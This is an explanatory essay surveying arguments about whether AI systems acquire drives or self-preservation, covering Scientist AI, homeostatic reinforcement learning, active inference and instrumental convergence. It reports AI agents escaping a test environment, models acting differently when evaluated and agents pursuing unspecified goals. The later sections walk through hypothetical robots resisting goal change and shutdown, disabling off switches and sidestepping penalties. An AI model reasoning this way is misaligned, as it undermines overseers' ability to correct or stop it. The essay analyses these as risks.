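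The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that dog breeding meets the same conditions. Breeders often kill dogs that attack people or stop them from reproducing, and many breeds have become meek as a result. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction. If people do, the population is domesticated, and selection favours whatever they want. By this test AI is domesticated too, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild. Engineers also borrow ideas from unrelated systems and redesign whole systems at once, whereas evolution mostly works through small changes within a line of descent.

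Domesticated AI could still be dangerous, since breeders have produced vicious fighting dogs and an army could commission lethal AI. But Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks conflates a broad definition of natural selection, which AI development meets, with the blind kind that makes animals selfish.

One difficulty is that an AI might understand how people select it and hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich answer that this assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. For selection to be the source, AI systems would have to become slightly more selfish over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it, and Boudry and Friederich know of no good reason to expect this. That is a fair reply to Hendrycks, but selfish behaviour could start in some other way, such as through instrumental convergence, and then survive selection by hiding. In *Why HAL 9000 Feared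 Death (and Real AIs Don't)* (2026), Boudry concludes that people should not expect a survival instinct in AI unless they let it evolve through blind selection. His joint paper with Friederich doesn't support this broader claim, because it leaves instrumental convergence, the main rival explanation, outside its scope.

Boudry also argues, in *What Does AI Want?* (2026), that people confuse two meanings of "goal". An animal's goals are drives that it carries into every situation, tied to a self that it tries to preserve, while a program's goals are narrow targets that depend on context. He thinks people make the same mistake with "deception". A moth with deceptive markings doesn't know that it is deceiving anyone, but the genes for the markings spread if the deception works. He says a language model that misleads a user has no such stake, because its future copies do not depend on whether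 the user believes it.

The last step is open to doubt, since developers decide which models to keep partly by testing them, and a model that fools the tests may be kept. In an exchange with Boudry in PNAS, a group of biologists and AI researchers argued that as AI grows more complex, developers will be able to judge it only by its outward behaviour. Boudry answers that breeders managed for millennia without knowing any genetics. But dogs presumably did not know when a breeder was testing them. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which AI models detected an evaluation and changed their behaviour.

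Both sides agree that it would be dangerous for AI systems to copy themselves without human control. Boudry and Friederich call this "going feral" and consider it a grave danger, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Readers of his essay objected that AI might cause serious trouble without copying itself, and pointed to the OpenAI agents that broke out of a test environment in 2026 and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The incident does not refute his account of selection, because blind selection did not produce those agents, but it does suggest that domesticated AI can cause serious trouble. Domestication could make this more likely, because customers may prefer agents that persist despite obstacles.

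### Long tasks and wanting

Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2023 that wanting amounts to persistence of this kind. In his behavioural sense, a system "wants" an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whether or not it feels anything. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but people might reasonably start to say so if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

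Soares thinks the ability to do long, difficult tasks is more or less the same thing as this kind of wanting. A robot building a colony will meet dust storms, broken cranes and unforeseen problems. If it switched to a new target each time, it would never build the colony. A robot that finishes must keep returning to the same target, so from the outside it will seem to want the colony.

He also claims, with less argument, that the target need not be the one the developers intended. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but they ended up with desires for food, warmth and friends, and later invented birth control. A machine trained to finish long tasks might similarly end up with a mix of goals that only roughly match its training. If someone then tried to shut it down, it would treat that person as another obstacle.

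The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks this argument conflates two kinds of wanting. A system might be very good at answering "Which action would best achieve X?" without wanting X. One could test this by asking about Y instead. If the system plans just as well for Y, the user controls the target by changing the question. Arguments that AI is dangerous depend on people being unable to control or test what it wants, so if wanting only means pursuing an assigned task, it doesn't follow that a system with wants will undermine safety measures.

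Soares answered part of this by arguing that the real world is too chaotic for anyone to write a full plan in advance, so something has to keep adjusting the plan as events unfold. One response is to ask the system for a new plan after each event, which it can provide without wanting anything between requests. But then the system and whatever keeps asking it together have a stable target. Such a target can be very limited. A chess program will find a way to win against almost any move, but it does nothing if its opponent knocks over the board.

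Christiano seems right that skill at long tasks does not by itself make a system resist control. To show that such a system would resist, Soares needs his second claim, which he supports least, though some recent behaviour fits it. Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), writes that agents have escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and have coordinated towards goals that nobody specified. The cheating could come from pursuing an assigned task too hard, but the unspecified goals are harder to reconcile with the idea that users choose a system's goals.

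### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio shares much of Soares's concern. He proposes removing goals from the part of the system that reasons, and calls the result Scientist AI. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) say that an agent has intelligence, the ability to act, and goals, and argue that an AI needs all three to escape human control. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and could only compute probabilities.

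On this view, a goal is a preference for one outcome over another, all else being equal. A chess program has a goal because it prefers winning to losing. A program that sorts photographs has none if its training rewards only a good fit to the data. It would acquire a goal if its designers gave one category twice the weight of another, because it would then lean towards that category for a reason unrelated to the evidence.

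The 2025 design has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses them to answer questions. In this design "world model" means a generator of explanations, which is broader than a predictor of what follows an action. The probability of an answer Y to a question X is an average over the theories:

P(Y | X, data) = sum over theories of P(theory | data) × P(Y | X, theory)

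A theory gets more weight the better it fits the data and the shorter it is. Each extra bit in its description halves its initial probability. Suppose two theories about a new drug fit the data equally well, but one takes two more bits to describe. The shorter theory gets a weight of 0.8 and the longer one 0.2. If the shorter theory implies a 1% chance of serious harm and the longer one 50%, the system should report 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.5, or about 11%. Ordinary training might settle on the shorter theory alone and report 1%.

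Bengio's organisation, LawZero, is developing the idea. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026), it started in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists. Fortin (2026), in *ALL IN 2026*, reports that Canada and Germany have since committed up to $300 million. The design in LawZero's 2026 paper works like this:

1. Software rewrites the training data to separate facts from claims. If someone wrote "AI will never surpass humans", the record says that this person wrote it, and whether it is true becomes an unknown for the system to estimate. Text about wanting to live becomes evidence about its author, where an ordinary language model would learn to imitate it.
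2. A neural network, the Predictor, learns to estimate how probable each statement is given all the data.
3. For harder questions, an Explainer proposes intermediate statements, like the steps of a proof, and the Predictor estimates how likely each one is to be true.
4. Ordinary code, the Scaffold, decides what to release. It uses the Predictor as a guardrail, and withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the estimated odds of a specified harm too much.

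LawZero's crucial rule is that training must never reward the Predictor for what its answers cause. If the developers released two versions and kept the one whose forecasts came true more often, they might favour a version whose forecasts made the world more predictable, so the rule forbids this. They may add the outcomes to the data for a later training run, but they must choose between versions using only the data they already had. The Predictor also keeps no memory from one question to the next.

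Bengio and colleagues support this with a theorem about the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would cause too much harm even behind the guardrail:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

They group untrained Predictors by their score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. For example, driving 100 healthy users of a mental-health chatbot into crisis might require a guardrail to misjudge 100 critical messages to each user. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They expect C to be small because nothing in training steers Predictors towards harm.

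The paper gives that number only as an illustration, and errors in a neural network are often far from independent. A single tendency to underestimate one kind of harm could produce all 10,000 errors. The proof is a few lines of algebra if C is assumed to be limited, but nobody can compute C or R directly. Critics could refute the claim that R is small by finding many dangerous Predictors with similar scores, but failing to find them would not prove it. LawZero also has no complete algorithm for the first step, separating facts from claims. The theorem is therefore best read as a precise statement of what would have to be true for Scientist AI to be safe.

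It is also uncertain how capable such a system could be. Byrnes once liked a similar idea, a learned model with no judge, but came to doubt that it could solve hard problems. A good thinker has to learn when to break a problem down and when to give up on a dead end, and he believes this requires rewards. LawZero does allow a kind of reward, because a component that chooses which database to search can learn from whether the search improved the prediction. Scientist AI would thus have an objective, but it would concern only accuracy, and it is unclear whether that is enough to compete with AI trained on results in the world.

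### When people act on the answers

A system that only answers questions still affects the world if people act on its answers. Suppose that a forecast of a 90% chance of a bank's failure would cause a panic and make the chance 90%, while a forecast of 5% would keep depositors calm and make it 5%. Either forecast would be accurate once published, so a system with a hidden preference could choose between them without losing accuracy.

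In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed asking the system what would happen if nobody saw its answer. The system then doesn't have to choose among answers that would each come true if released, but depositors want to know what will happen after they read the forecast. The 2026 design calculates the effect of releasing each answer, and if several would come true, the Scaffold picks one by a written rule, such as the lowest risk of harm. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) has the system report a set of values so that it doesn't have to pick one. The paper also points out that people consult such a system because they want its answers to influence them, so removing all influence would defeat the purpose.

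A more serious problem is that someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent. A short program could ask it what an agent with a certain goal would do next, carry out the answer, report the result and ask again. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this. The loop has the same structure as the corridor robot's planner, with Scientist AI making the predictions and the program supplying the goal. The Predictor would still pass Christiano's test, because it would answer questions about any other goal just as well. But the whole loop could want something in Soares's sense, and it might protect itself to get it.

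LawZero answers that the goal would at least be in code that people can read, and that a second copy of Scientist AI could check each action before the program carried it out. The 2025 paper adds that technical measures won't be enough without laws and treaties, since a user could build the loop on purpose. The 2026 theorem covers only the Predictor, and the safety of agents built on top of it remains future work.

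## The view that intelligent behaviour depends on drives

Hawkins, Drexler and Bengio would keep motives out of the part of a machine that thinks. Some neuroscientists, biologists and AI researchers reply that this would remove something intelligent behaviour needs. An animal gets thirsty, looks for water before food, and learns which paths lead to the river because some states of its body are better for it than others. Researchers have proposed several theories to make this idea precise, and these differ a good deal in what a machine would need.

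### Reward as the relief of a need

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. An engineer defines the reward for a machine. In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin (2014) proposed an explanation for where an animal's reward comes from.

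Bodies keep variables such as temperature and blood sugar close to a set point, which physiologists call homeostasis. Keramati and Gutkin define the drive as the distance between the body's present state and its set points. The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces that distance. For a single need, using squared distance:

D(h) = (h* − h)²

reward = D(h) − D(h + k)

Here h is the current level of a variable such as blood sugar, h* is its set point, and k is the amount a meal adds. Suppose the set point is 100 and a meal adds 10.

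| Level before the meal | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 400 | 100 | 300 |
| 90 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 95 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| 98 | 4 | 64 | −60 |

The meal is worth a lot to a hungry animal. It is worth nothing to an animal at level 95, because eating would leave it as far above the set point as it started below. At level 98, eating is a punishment because it would leave the animal farther from the set point than before.

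Keramati and Gutkin's theory builds on Hull's and fixes some of its faults. Hull could not explain why animals eat before they are hungry, or why money motivates anyone, since a coin relieves no bodily need. In the newer model, a learning algorithm receives the reward and passes its value back to whatever predicts it, such as a coin or a warning signal. The simulated animal learned to warm itself when it saw a cue that came before a temperature-lowering drug, as real animals do.

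Their main result is that seeking reward and keeping the body stable are the same objective, provided that the animal discounts the future. With discrete time steps, the reason fits on one line:

r(0) + γr(1) + γ²r(2) + … = D(0) − (1 − γ) × [D(1) + γD(2) + γ²D(3) + …]

Each reward r(t) is D(t) − D(t+1), and γ is the discount factor. The animal can't change its starting drive, D(0), so if γ is below 1, it can increase its total reward only by keeping its drive low afterwards, especially early on. Without discounting, the total depends only on the animal's starting and final drive, so a plan that takes it close to starvation earns the same total reward as one that keeps it fed throughout, if both end at the same drive.

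The model also suggests how an animal could learn to avoid deadly states without experiencing them. Keramati and Gutkin started a simulated agent 30 units from its set point with no information about which actions were good. In a million steps it never strayed more than 40 units from the set point, because each small move in the wrong direction brought a small punishment. This works when danger comes on gradually, as with cooling or thirst, but it would not help an animal avoid a sudden danger such as a cliff.

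Drives can also mislead an animal. It has to estimate from taste how well a meal will meet its needs, and Keramati and Gutkin suggest that saccharin appeals to animals because its taste makes them overestimate its value as food. To model overeating, they give very tasty food a bonus that does not depend on need. In the example above, a bonus of 150 would make a meal at the set point worth 50, so the agent would eat more than its body needs.

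In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio argue that an intelligent agent in a changing and unpredictable world should have self-preservation as its own "meta-goal", as organisms do. They point out that researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without saying whose goals they are. A machine with the goal of preserving itself would have something at stake in what it did.

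However, Keramati and Gutkin's equations don't require a body. If h is a robot's position and h* is the kitchen, the reward is the decrease in squared distance to the kitchen, and the drive becomes an ordinary supplied goal. Keramati and Gutkin treat the set points as determined by evolution, but a designer could choose a machine's set points. Their theory explains well where animals' rewards come from, but it doesn't show that a machine's rewards must have the same source.

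Man and Damasio must therefore also assume that the world will change in ways no designer can anticipate when setting a machine's objective, and that a machine that cares about its own survival will cope better. This is plausible for a robot that works alone for years, but much less so for one that people can repair and redirect. A machine with a will to survive may also resist being switched off, and Zador and LeCun were reassured that nobody had to build one.

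### The steering subsystem

Steven Byrnes bases his argument on how the brain is organised. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, last revised in January 2026, he develops the division he used to criticise Hawkins, between a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the human brain and starts out producing random, useless signals. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains specific instructions from the genome. When the body is short of food, for example, it produces a sensation of hunger, starts rewarding the cortex for getting food, and reduces fertility and sensitivity to pain.

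Differences in built-in rewards would explain how similar learning algorithms produce very different animals. A squirrel's cortex and a human's each learn behaviour useful to their own species, largely because their steering subsystems reward different things. To simplify, the squirrel's rewards burying nuts and the human's rewards social status. Engineers do much the same when they change the data and the reward to train one algorithm to play either chess or Go.

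Byrnes also uses this division to explain why the brain processes sights and smells twice. A mouse should run from an expanding dark shape overhead, because it may be a bird of prey. The genome can't connect the mouse's visual cortex to its escape reflex, because the cortex learns from scratch and nobody could predict which of its neurons will come to represent birds. The steering subsystem therefore has a crude bird detector of its own. It has no abstract concepts such as debt, so a person's wish to get out of debt must be learned from simpler innate rewards.

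Byrnes concludes that all motivation, including the desire to understand the universe, ultimately comes from the steering subsystem. But he thinks general intelligence requires very few human drives. Curiosity is probably necessary early in training, and a tendency to attend to human speech and activity may be too. Social instincts are not necessary, because high-functioning sociopaths can master science and carry out elaborate plans with social instincts very unlike other people's. He also considers hunger, pain and fear of spiders optional. Designers could also invent drives that no animal has, such as a drive to raise a bank balance. Like LeCun, he wants built-in signals but doesn't think they must resemble an animal's.

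His recent work is about which drives to build. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), he called for researchers to study this problem directly. Its companion, *Reward Function Design* (2025), explains why he thinks the usual approach will fail. Almost all reward functions engineers write depend only on what a system visibly does. A penalty for lying is then in effect a penalty for getting caught lying, so a capable system will learn to avoid getting caught.

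Byrnes thinks the reward in people's social drives depends partly on what a person is thinking. Someone who realises an hour later that a confusing remark was a compliment feels the pleasure then, though nothing has changed in the outside world. A machine's reward function could work similarly if it could read parts of the machine's neural network.

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026), Byrnes considers which human drives to copy. "Sympathy Reward" makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering. "Approval Reward" makes it pleasant to think that a friend approves of oneself and unpleasant to think that a friend disapproves. Byrnes believes pride and respect for norms grow out of Approval Reward. He would leave out the drives that make people enjoy an enemy's suffering or want to pick fights.

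Sympathy alone would be dangerous in a very powerful machine, which might maximise pleasure by strapping everyone to a heroin drip. The drive for approval is supposed to prevent this by making the machine proud of being honest and of respecting what people want. Byrnes worries that human honesty may depend on a small chance of getting caught, which a superintelligent machine could eliminate. He argues both sides and considers the overall problem unsolved. He proposes the social drives to make a machine decent, and assumes it would already be intelligent without them.

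Language models are the most obvious difficulty for extending Byrnes's account of the brain to all intelligent systems, because they acquired considerable ability without anything like a hypothalamus. Byrnes accepts this. He attributes their abilities mainly to copying human text, with reinforcement learning (RL) in a smaller role, as the title of *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026) indicates. In *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (2026), he puts today's language models mostly outside the class of systems that worry him. A defender of drives can reply that the people who wrote the text had drives, so the models inherited the results of motivated learning. That may be true, but it means a system can acquire those results second-hand. Byrnes's argument is much stronger for machines that have to learn from their own rewards, as brains do.

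### Active inference and the dark room

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of active inference seems to do without reward. It treats the brain as a model that predicts sensory input. The "surprise" of an observation is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives it, so less probable observations are more surprising. An organism can reduce surprise by changing its beliefs or by acting to make its predictions come true. For example, the theory would describe a person who feels cold and puts on a coat as acting to fulfil their model's prediction of a body temperature of 37°C.

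To choose between plans, the agent compares their expected free energy, G, and favours plans with a low value. *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024) splits it into two terms, risk and ambiguity:

G(π) = D_KL[Q(o | π) ‖ P_C(o)] + E[H(P(o | s))]

- π is the plan, o is an observation such as a gauge reading, and s is the true state of the world.
- Q(o | π) is how probable the agent thinks each observation would be under the plan.
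- P_C(o) is the preferred distribution, which gives high probability to the observations that the agent "expects" in the sense of wanting them.
- The first term is risk. D_KL measures how far the predicted observations are from the preferred ones, and is zero if they match.
- The second term is ambiguity. H measures how unpredictable the observation would be even if the agent knew the true state, and E averages this over the states that the plan might lead to.

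Suppose a robot's preferred distribution assigns a probability of 0.9 to a "full" battery reading and 0.1 to an "empty" one. The robot can go to the charger or keep working. If it keeps working, the battery is equally likely to be full or empty. It can work in the warm corridor, where its gauge is perfectly accurate, or in the cold yard, where the gauge gives random readings.

| Plan | Predicted chance of "full" | Risk | Ambiguity | G |
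|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the charger | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Carry on in the corridor | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Carry on in the yard | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 1.20 |

The robot goes to the charger because the reading it predicts there matches the one it prefers. The other two plans have the same risk, but in the yard the robot would learn nothing from its gauge.

The same quantity can also be written like this:

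G(π) = −E[ln P_C(o)] − information gain

In this form, the agent seeks both observations it prefers and observations that give it information. If the designers gave both readings equal preference, the robot would choose the corridor, where it has most to learn. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) explains that an agent that ignores preferences maximises the information it expects to gain. So unlike the corridor robot with its column of zeros, this robot has a reason to act even when it prefers no outcome. But seeking information is also an objective that the theory's designers built in.

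The best-known objection is the dark room problem. If organisms try to avoid surprise, they should find a dark, silent room and stay there, since nothing in it would surprise them. Thornton, Friston and Clark discussed the puzzle in 2012 as a conversation between an information theorist, a physicist and a philosopher. The standard answer is that surprise is always relative to a model. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* explains that natural selection can build innate prior beliefs into the model, such as an aversion to dehydration or low blood sugar. A person in a dark room would soon be hungry and thirsty, which is very surprising under such a model. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* points out that a bat might be quite comfortable there.

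The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has renewed the objection, arguing that the dark room's lack of appeal shows that perception and action serve purposes beyond reducing surprise. A review, *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, replies that he overlooks how models differ between species and individuals. The reply succeeds, but it concedes much of his point. Seeking predictability alone would not make anyone leave the room, and the innate expectations that do make them leave play the same role as hunger and thirst.

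Active inference keeps drives but represents them in the model as preferences. *Realising Active Inference in Variational Message Passing* (2021) treats the expected value of these preferences as equivalent to expected reward in reinforcement learning. Keramati and Gutkin make the same connection starting from drives. They propose that the probability of finding an animal in a bodily state is proportional to e^(−D), where D is its drive in that state, so surprise equals drive plus a constant. Designers can also write an ordinary reward function into the preferences, according to *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025).

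Active inference is compatible with Hume's division between reason and passion. *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing* describes the usual philosophical view, on which beliefs are meant to fit the world, desires are meant to make the world fit them, and people learn the two in different ways. Active inference expresses both as probabilities, but the equation keeps them apart because Q is what the agent predicts and P_C is what it prefers. Evidence that a desert is dry should change a thirsty animal's Q but not its preference for water.

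The equation works equally well with preferences unrelated to survival. *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap* (2026) defines an agent's preferences over the latent states of a learned world model, so that the planner can use them directly. These preferences are a supplied goal if a user can replace them, and drives otherwise. Active inference gives a principled way to combine pursuing preferences with gathering information, but it does not settle which kind of preference an intelligent machine needs.

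### Goals of one's own

The biologist and philosopher Johannes Jaeger thinks that a machine's goal isn't really its own if someone else supplied it. He argues in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023) that only living things are agents, because only they make themselves. A cell's metabolism produces proteins and fats, which take their working shapes only if the fluid inside the cell is carefully regulated. The cell regulates this fluid with a membrane and transport proteins that its metabolism produced. These processes depend on each other, and the cell dies if any of them stops.

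Jaeger argues that goals come from this loop. An organism's first goal, which nobody gave it, is to go on existing. To achieve this, it must act suitably in its surroundings, as a bacterium does when it swims towards nutrients, but it needs no thought or intention. People supply an algorithm's objective, data and computing environment, so the algorithm "always acts on behalf of an agent, or it does not act at all". Jaeger adds that organisms live in a "large world", where information is scarce and misleading and they must work out what the problem is, whereas algorithms operate in a "small world" of well-defined data. He concludes that true general intelligence is extremely unlikely to come from algorithms, and that if anyone creates it, it will come from a biology laboratory.

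Jaeger accepts that a program can choose between tasks or objectives without direct human intervention and may outdo people at particular tasks, but he denies that this amounts to having goals. He also accepts that programmers can imitate self-making processes in software, but he believes the imitation would always be incomplete and denies that it would give the program goals.

Much of the argument depends on his definitions. He counts setting one's own goals as part of general intelligence, so a machine without that ability fails by definition, however well it performs. He also includes dealing with ambiguity, but that part of the argument is weaker now that language models routinely handle loosely worded requests. He may still be right that only organisms have goals of their own, but a planner can pursue a goal without owning it, and the corridor robot would take the same route whether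 or not the goal was its own.

Jaeger's claim that algorithms always act on someone's behalf also doesn't help much in predicting what they will do. Bengio has described AI agents that coordinated towards goals nobody specified. Jaeger could say that these were not really the agents' own goals, but people would still have to deal with the behaviour.

### Priorities between tasks

A more practical argument for drives is that a machine in the real world has several things to do at once and must decide which matters most. Suri argues in *To function in the real world, AI needs motivation* that robots need motivation to select the right kind of action and pursue it with the right intensity. He does not think this requires conscious feeling. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, yet it becomes more willing to cross an unpleasant barrier to reach food when it is hungry. The Transmitter's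 *NeuroAI and the hidden complexity of agency* makes the related point that animals balance competing objectives over long periods. On this view, engineers can't get the same result just by joining modules for perception, planning and action.

Keramati and Gutkin's theory shows how drives could do this. With two needs, one version of their formula is:

D = √(a⁴ + b⁴)

Here a and b are how far the animal is below its set points for food and water. With only one need, the formula reduces to the squared distance used earlier. If a is 20 and the animal isn't thirsty, a meal that adds 10 is worth 300. If b is 30, the same meal is worth only about 79, while a drink that adds 10 is worth about 419. Severe thirst makes food less attractive, and the animal drinks first without a separate rule for ranking its needs.

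But a designer could use the same formula for a delivery robot, with a and b as how many minutes late two parcels are. The robot would turn to the more overdue parcel first, and its priorities would shift as the delays changed. It would need no feelings, and its survival would not depend on the parcels. Fixed task weights would be too rigid for this, but weights that change with the situation are enough. LeCun's configurator is supposed to set such weights.

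*Cognitive behavior emerging in mechanical systems through reservoir encoding and active inference* (2026) gives an extreme example of preferences without needs. In one case the controlled system is a beam, which gains nothing by bending. The designers want it to bend, so they assign higher preferences to larger sensor signals by hand. The relative sizes of the preferences determine how much each one influences the choice of action.

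The designer's solution still has a gap. Someone has to decide how to weigh a late parcel against a blocked fire exit, and may not foresee that the two will ever conflict. Animals have the advantage that all their needs affect survival and reproduction, so evolution could adjust the relative priority of those needs over millions of years. This suggests that setting priorities is hard, but it is weaker evidence that priorities have to be based on survival.

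Successful behaviour also depends on more than priorities. In *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation*, Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (2026) put a simulated active-inference agent on a small grid with food and water. The agent could die of hunger, thirst or lack of oxygen, and to drink it had to go underwater, where its oxygen ran down. They compared two ways of helping it respond to an urgent need. One gave it more accurate information about the need that seemed most urgent, but less accurate information about the others. The other made food or water more desirable as the agent's estimate of its hunger or thirst rose.

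| Condition | Average share of the 120 steps survived |
|---|---|
| Neither change | 56% |
| Stronger preferences | 67% |
| Better information | 83% |
| Both | 94% |

On the original 11 layouts, the improvement from stronger preferences alone could have been due to chance, although both changes improved average survival on 72 further layouts. The comparison was also somewhat uneven, because the agent could get better information about oxygen but the changing preferences applied only to food and water. Even so, an agent with the same needs and preferences survived much longer when it could perceive its needs more accurately, so having drives had not been enough to make it competent.

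The experiment also showed that a drive can indirectly affect what an agent knows by determining where it goes. The agent with changing preferences stayed further from death, so it experienced a narrower range of hunger, thirst and oxygen levels. It learned the levels it visited slightly better than the unassisted agent did, but its model of its own body was worse overall because it rarely experienced the others.

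## The view that any goal brings self-preservation with it

Some researchers argue that a machine would protect itself simply because it has a task to finish, even if it has none of the needs, such as thirst, that lead animals to protect themselves.

### Omohundro's chess robot

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), published in a conference volume in 2008. He defined "drives" as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Despite the name, they are instrumental goals that nobody builds in. A system arrives at them by working out what would help it achieve the goal it already has.

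His example was a robot whose only goal is to win games of chess. He explained the reasoning in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) and extended it in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013). If the robot can predict the effects of its actions well enough, it will find several ways to win more games:

- A better search algorithm takes effort once and helps in every later game, so the robot has a reason to improve its own software.
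- Inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles for ever and never be better off. A robot that can inspect its own design has a reason to remove such flaws.
- If someone changed the robot's goal to include checkers, it would play less chess. By its present goal that is a loss, so it has a reason to resist the change.
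- An unplugged robot wins no games, so it has a reason to stop people unplugging it. If one person keeps trying, it has a reason to stop that person permanently, since nothing in its goal counts against murder.
- More computing power and money for chess tutors would improve its play, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks.

Omohundro allowed for exceptions. A robot might accept a new goal if the alternative was destruction, or adopt a desire for revenge to deter attackers. The exact goal also matters. If the designers tell the robot to maximise an internal counter of games won, it can increase the counter without playing.

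Omohundro doubted that designers could block these tendencies one at a time. If they gave the robot an aversion to changing its own code, for example, it might build a second machine to run the improved version. He recommended adding "prosocial" terms to the robot's goal, backed by laws and enforcement. LeCun's guardrails are similar terms, so the two disagree mainly about how hard the remedy will be to get right.

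### Bostrom's convergence thesis

Bostrom built on Omohundro's work in 2012 but avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Most people file tax returns to stay out of trouble, for example, but few would call that a drive. He argued that certain intermediate goals would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He listed five, and for most of them he also described cases where an agent would have little or no reason to pursue them.

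| Instrumental goal | Why it helps | When it may not |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists can keep working towards its goal | It can copy itself, so losing one copy matters little |
| Keeping its final goals | A future self with other goals would not pursue the present ones | Others can read its goals and will only cooperate if it changes them |
| Cognitive enhancement | Better reasoning leads to better decisions | Thinking is costly, or good advice is available |
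| Better technology | It produces the same results with less time and material | Developing it costs more than it is worth |
| Resources | Matter, energy and computing power are useful for almost any project | Rivals already hold them, or they cost too much to collect |

Bostrom considers it more fundamental for software to keep its final goals than to survive, because a program can move to another computer or leave a copy to carry on. He also gives the sea squirt as an example of an animal that can do without intelligence. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain.

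The thesis is appealing because it allows predictions about a machine whose final goals nobody knows. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) explains that the agent only has to be minimally rational about choosing means. An agent has at least some power to pursue its goals, whatever they are, as long as it is "alive", and loses all of that power when it dies.

Critics argue that an agent won't necessarily try to preserve itself just because survival is useful to it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that an agent usually has several final goals, and survival can help with one while harming the set as a whole. If a robot wants both to deliver coffee and to do as people ask, resisting shutdown would help with the first goal but hurt the second. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports an objection from the philosopher Gallow, who argues that if an agent's desires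 were picked at random, they would bias it towards some choices without guaranteeing any. The paper defends instrumental convergence but concedes that the argument for it establishes an incentive and does not predict behaviour. *AI prediction case study 5* suggests that humans may be a counterexample, because they have goals but seldom try to become more rational.

These are good objections to the claim that nearly all intelligent machines will fight to survive, but much weaker objections to the claim that a goal creates some incentive to survive. Whether that incentive is strong enough to affect what a machine does depends on what else the machine values, how likely a shutdown is, and what the machine would have to give up to prevent one.

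### Russell's coffee robot

Stuart Russell's version of the argument is that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. In his 2016 Scientific American article *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, he described a robot whose only directive is to fetch coffee. He argued that it would have a strong incentive to disable its off switch, or even to kill anyone who might interfere. Russell stressed that this wish to survive follows logically from having a purpose and is "not innate".

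A made-up example shows when the incentive is strong enough to matter. Suppose the robot scores 1 if the coffee arrives and 0 if it doesn't. On one trip, the only risk is a 5% chance that someone will switch the robot off. The robot can remove this risk by disabling the switch or locking everyone out of the corridor, but either precaution has a 1% chance of spoiling the delivery.

| What the robot does | Expected score, coffee only | Expected score with a penalty of 0.05 for disabling the switch |
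|---|---|---|
| Leaves the switch alone | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Disables the switch | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Locks everyone out | 0.99 | 0.99 |

If the robot's only goal is to deliver the coffee, it takes a precaution against being switched off, such as disabling its off switch or locking everyone out. A penalty above 0.04 for disabling the switch makes that option worse than leaving the switch alone. But the penalty doesn't apply to locking everyone out, so the robot does that instead. Once it has delivered the coffee, it no longer has a reason to prevent shutdown.

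The robot takes a precaution only if the risk of shutdown is greater than the loss from preventing it. If the risk were 0.5%, it would leave the switch alone even without a penalty. It also has to know about the switch, because a robot whose world model cannot predict a shutdown has no reason to prevent one.

Longer jobs make the incentive much stronger. Suppose the robot has to make 100 trips with the same 5% risk on each, and a shutdown is permanent. If it leaves the switch alone, the number of coffees it can expect to deliver is

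0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 19

If disabling the switch takes up one trip and removes the risk, the robot would deliver 99 coffees. The penalty would now have to be worth more than 80 coffees. For 1,000 trips it would have to be worth about 980, because a robot that leaves the switch alone would still deliver only 19 on average. A penalty large enough for a short errand can therefore be far too small for a long job.

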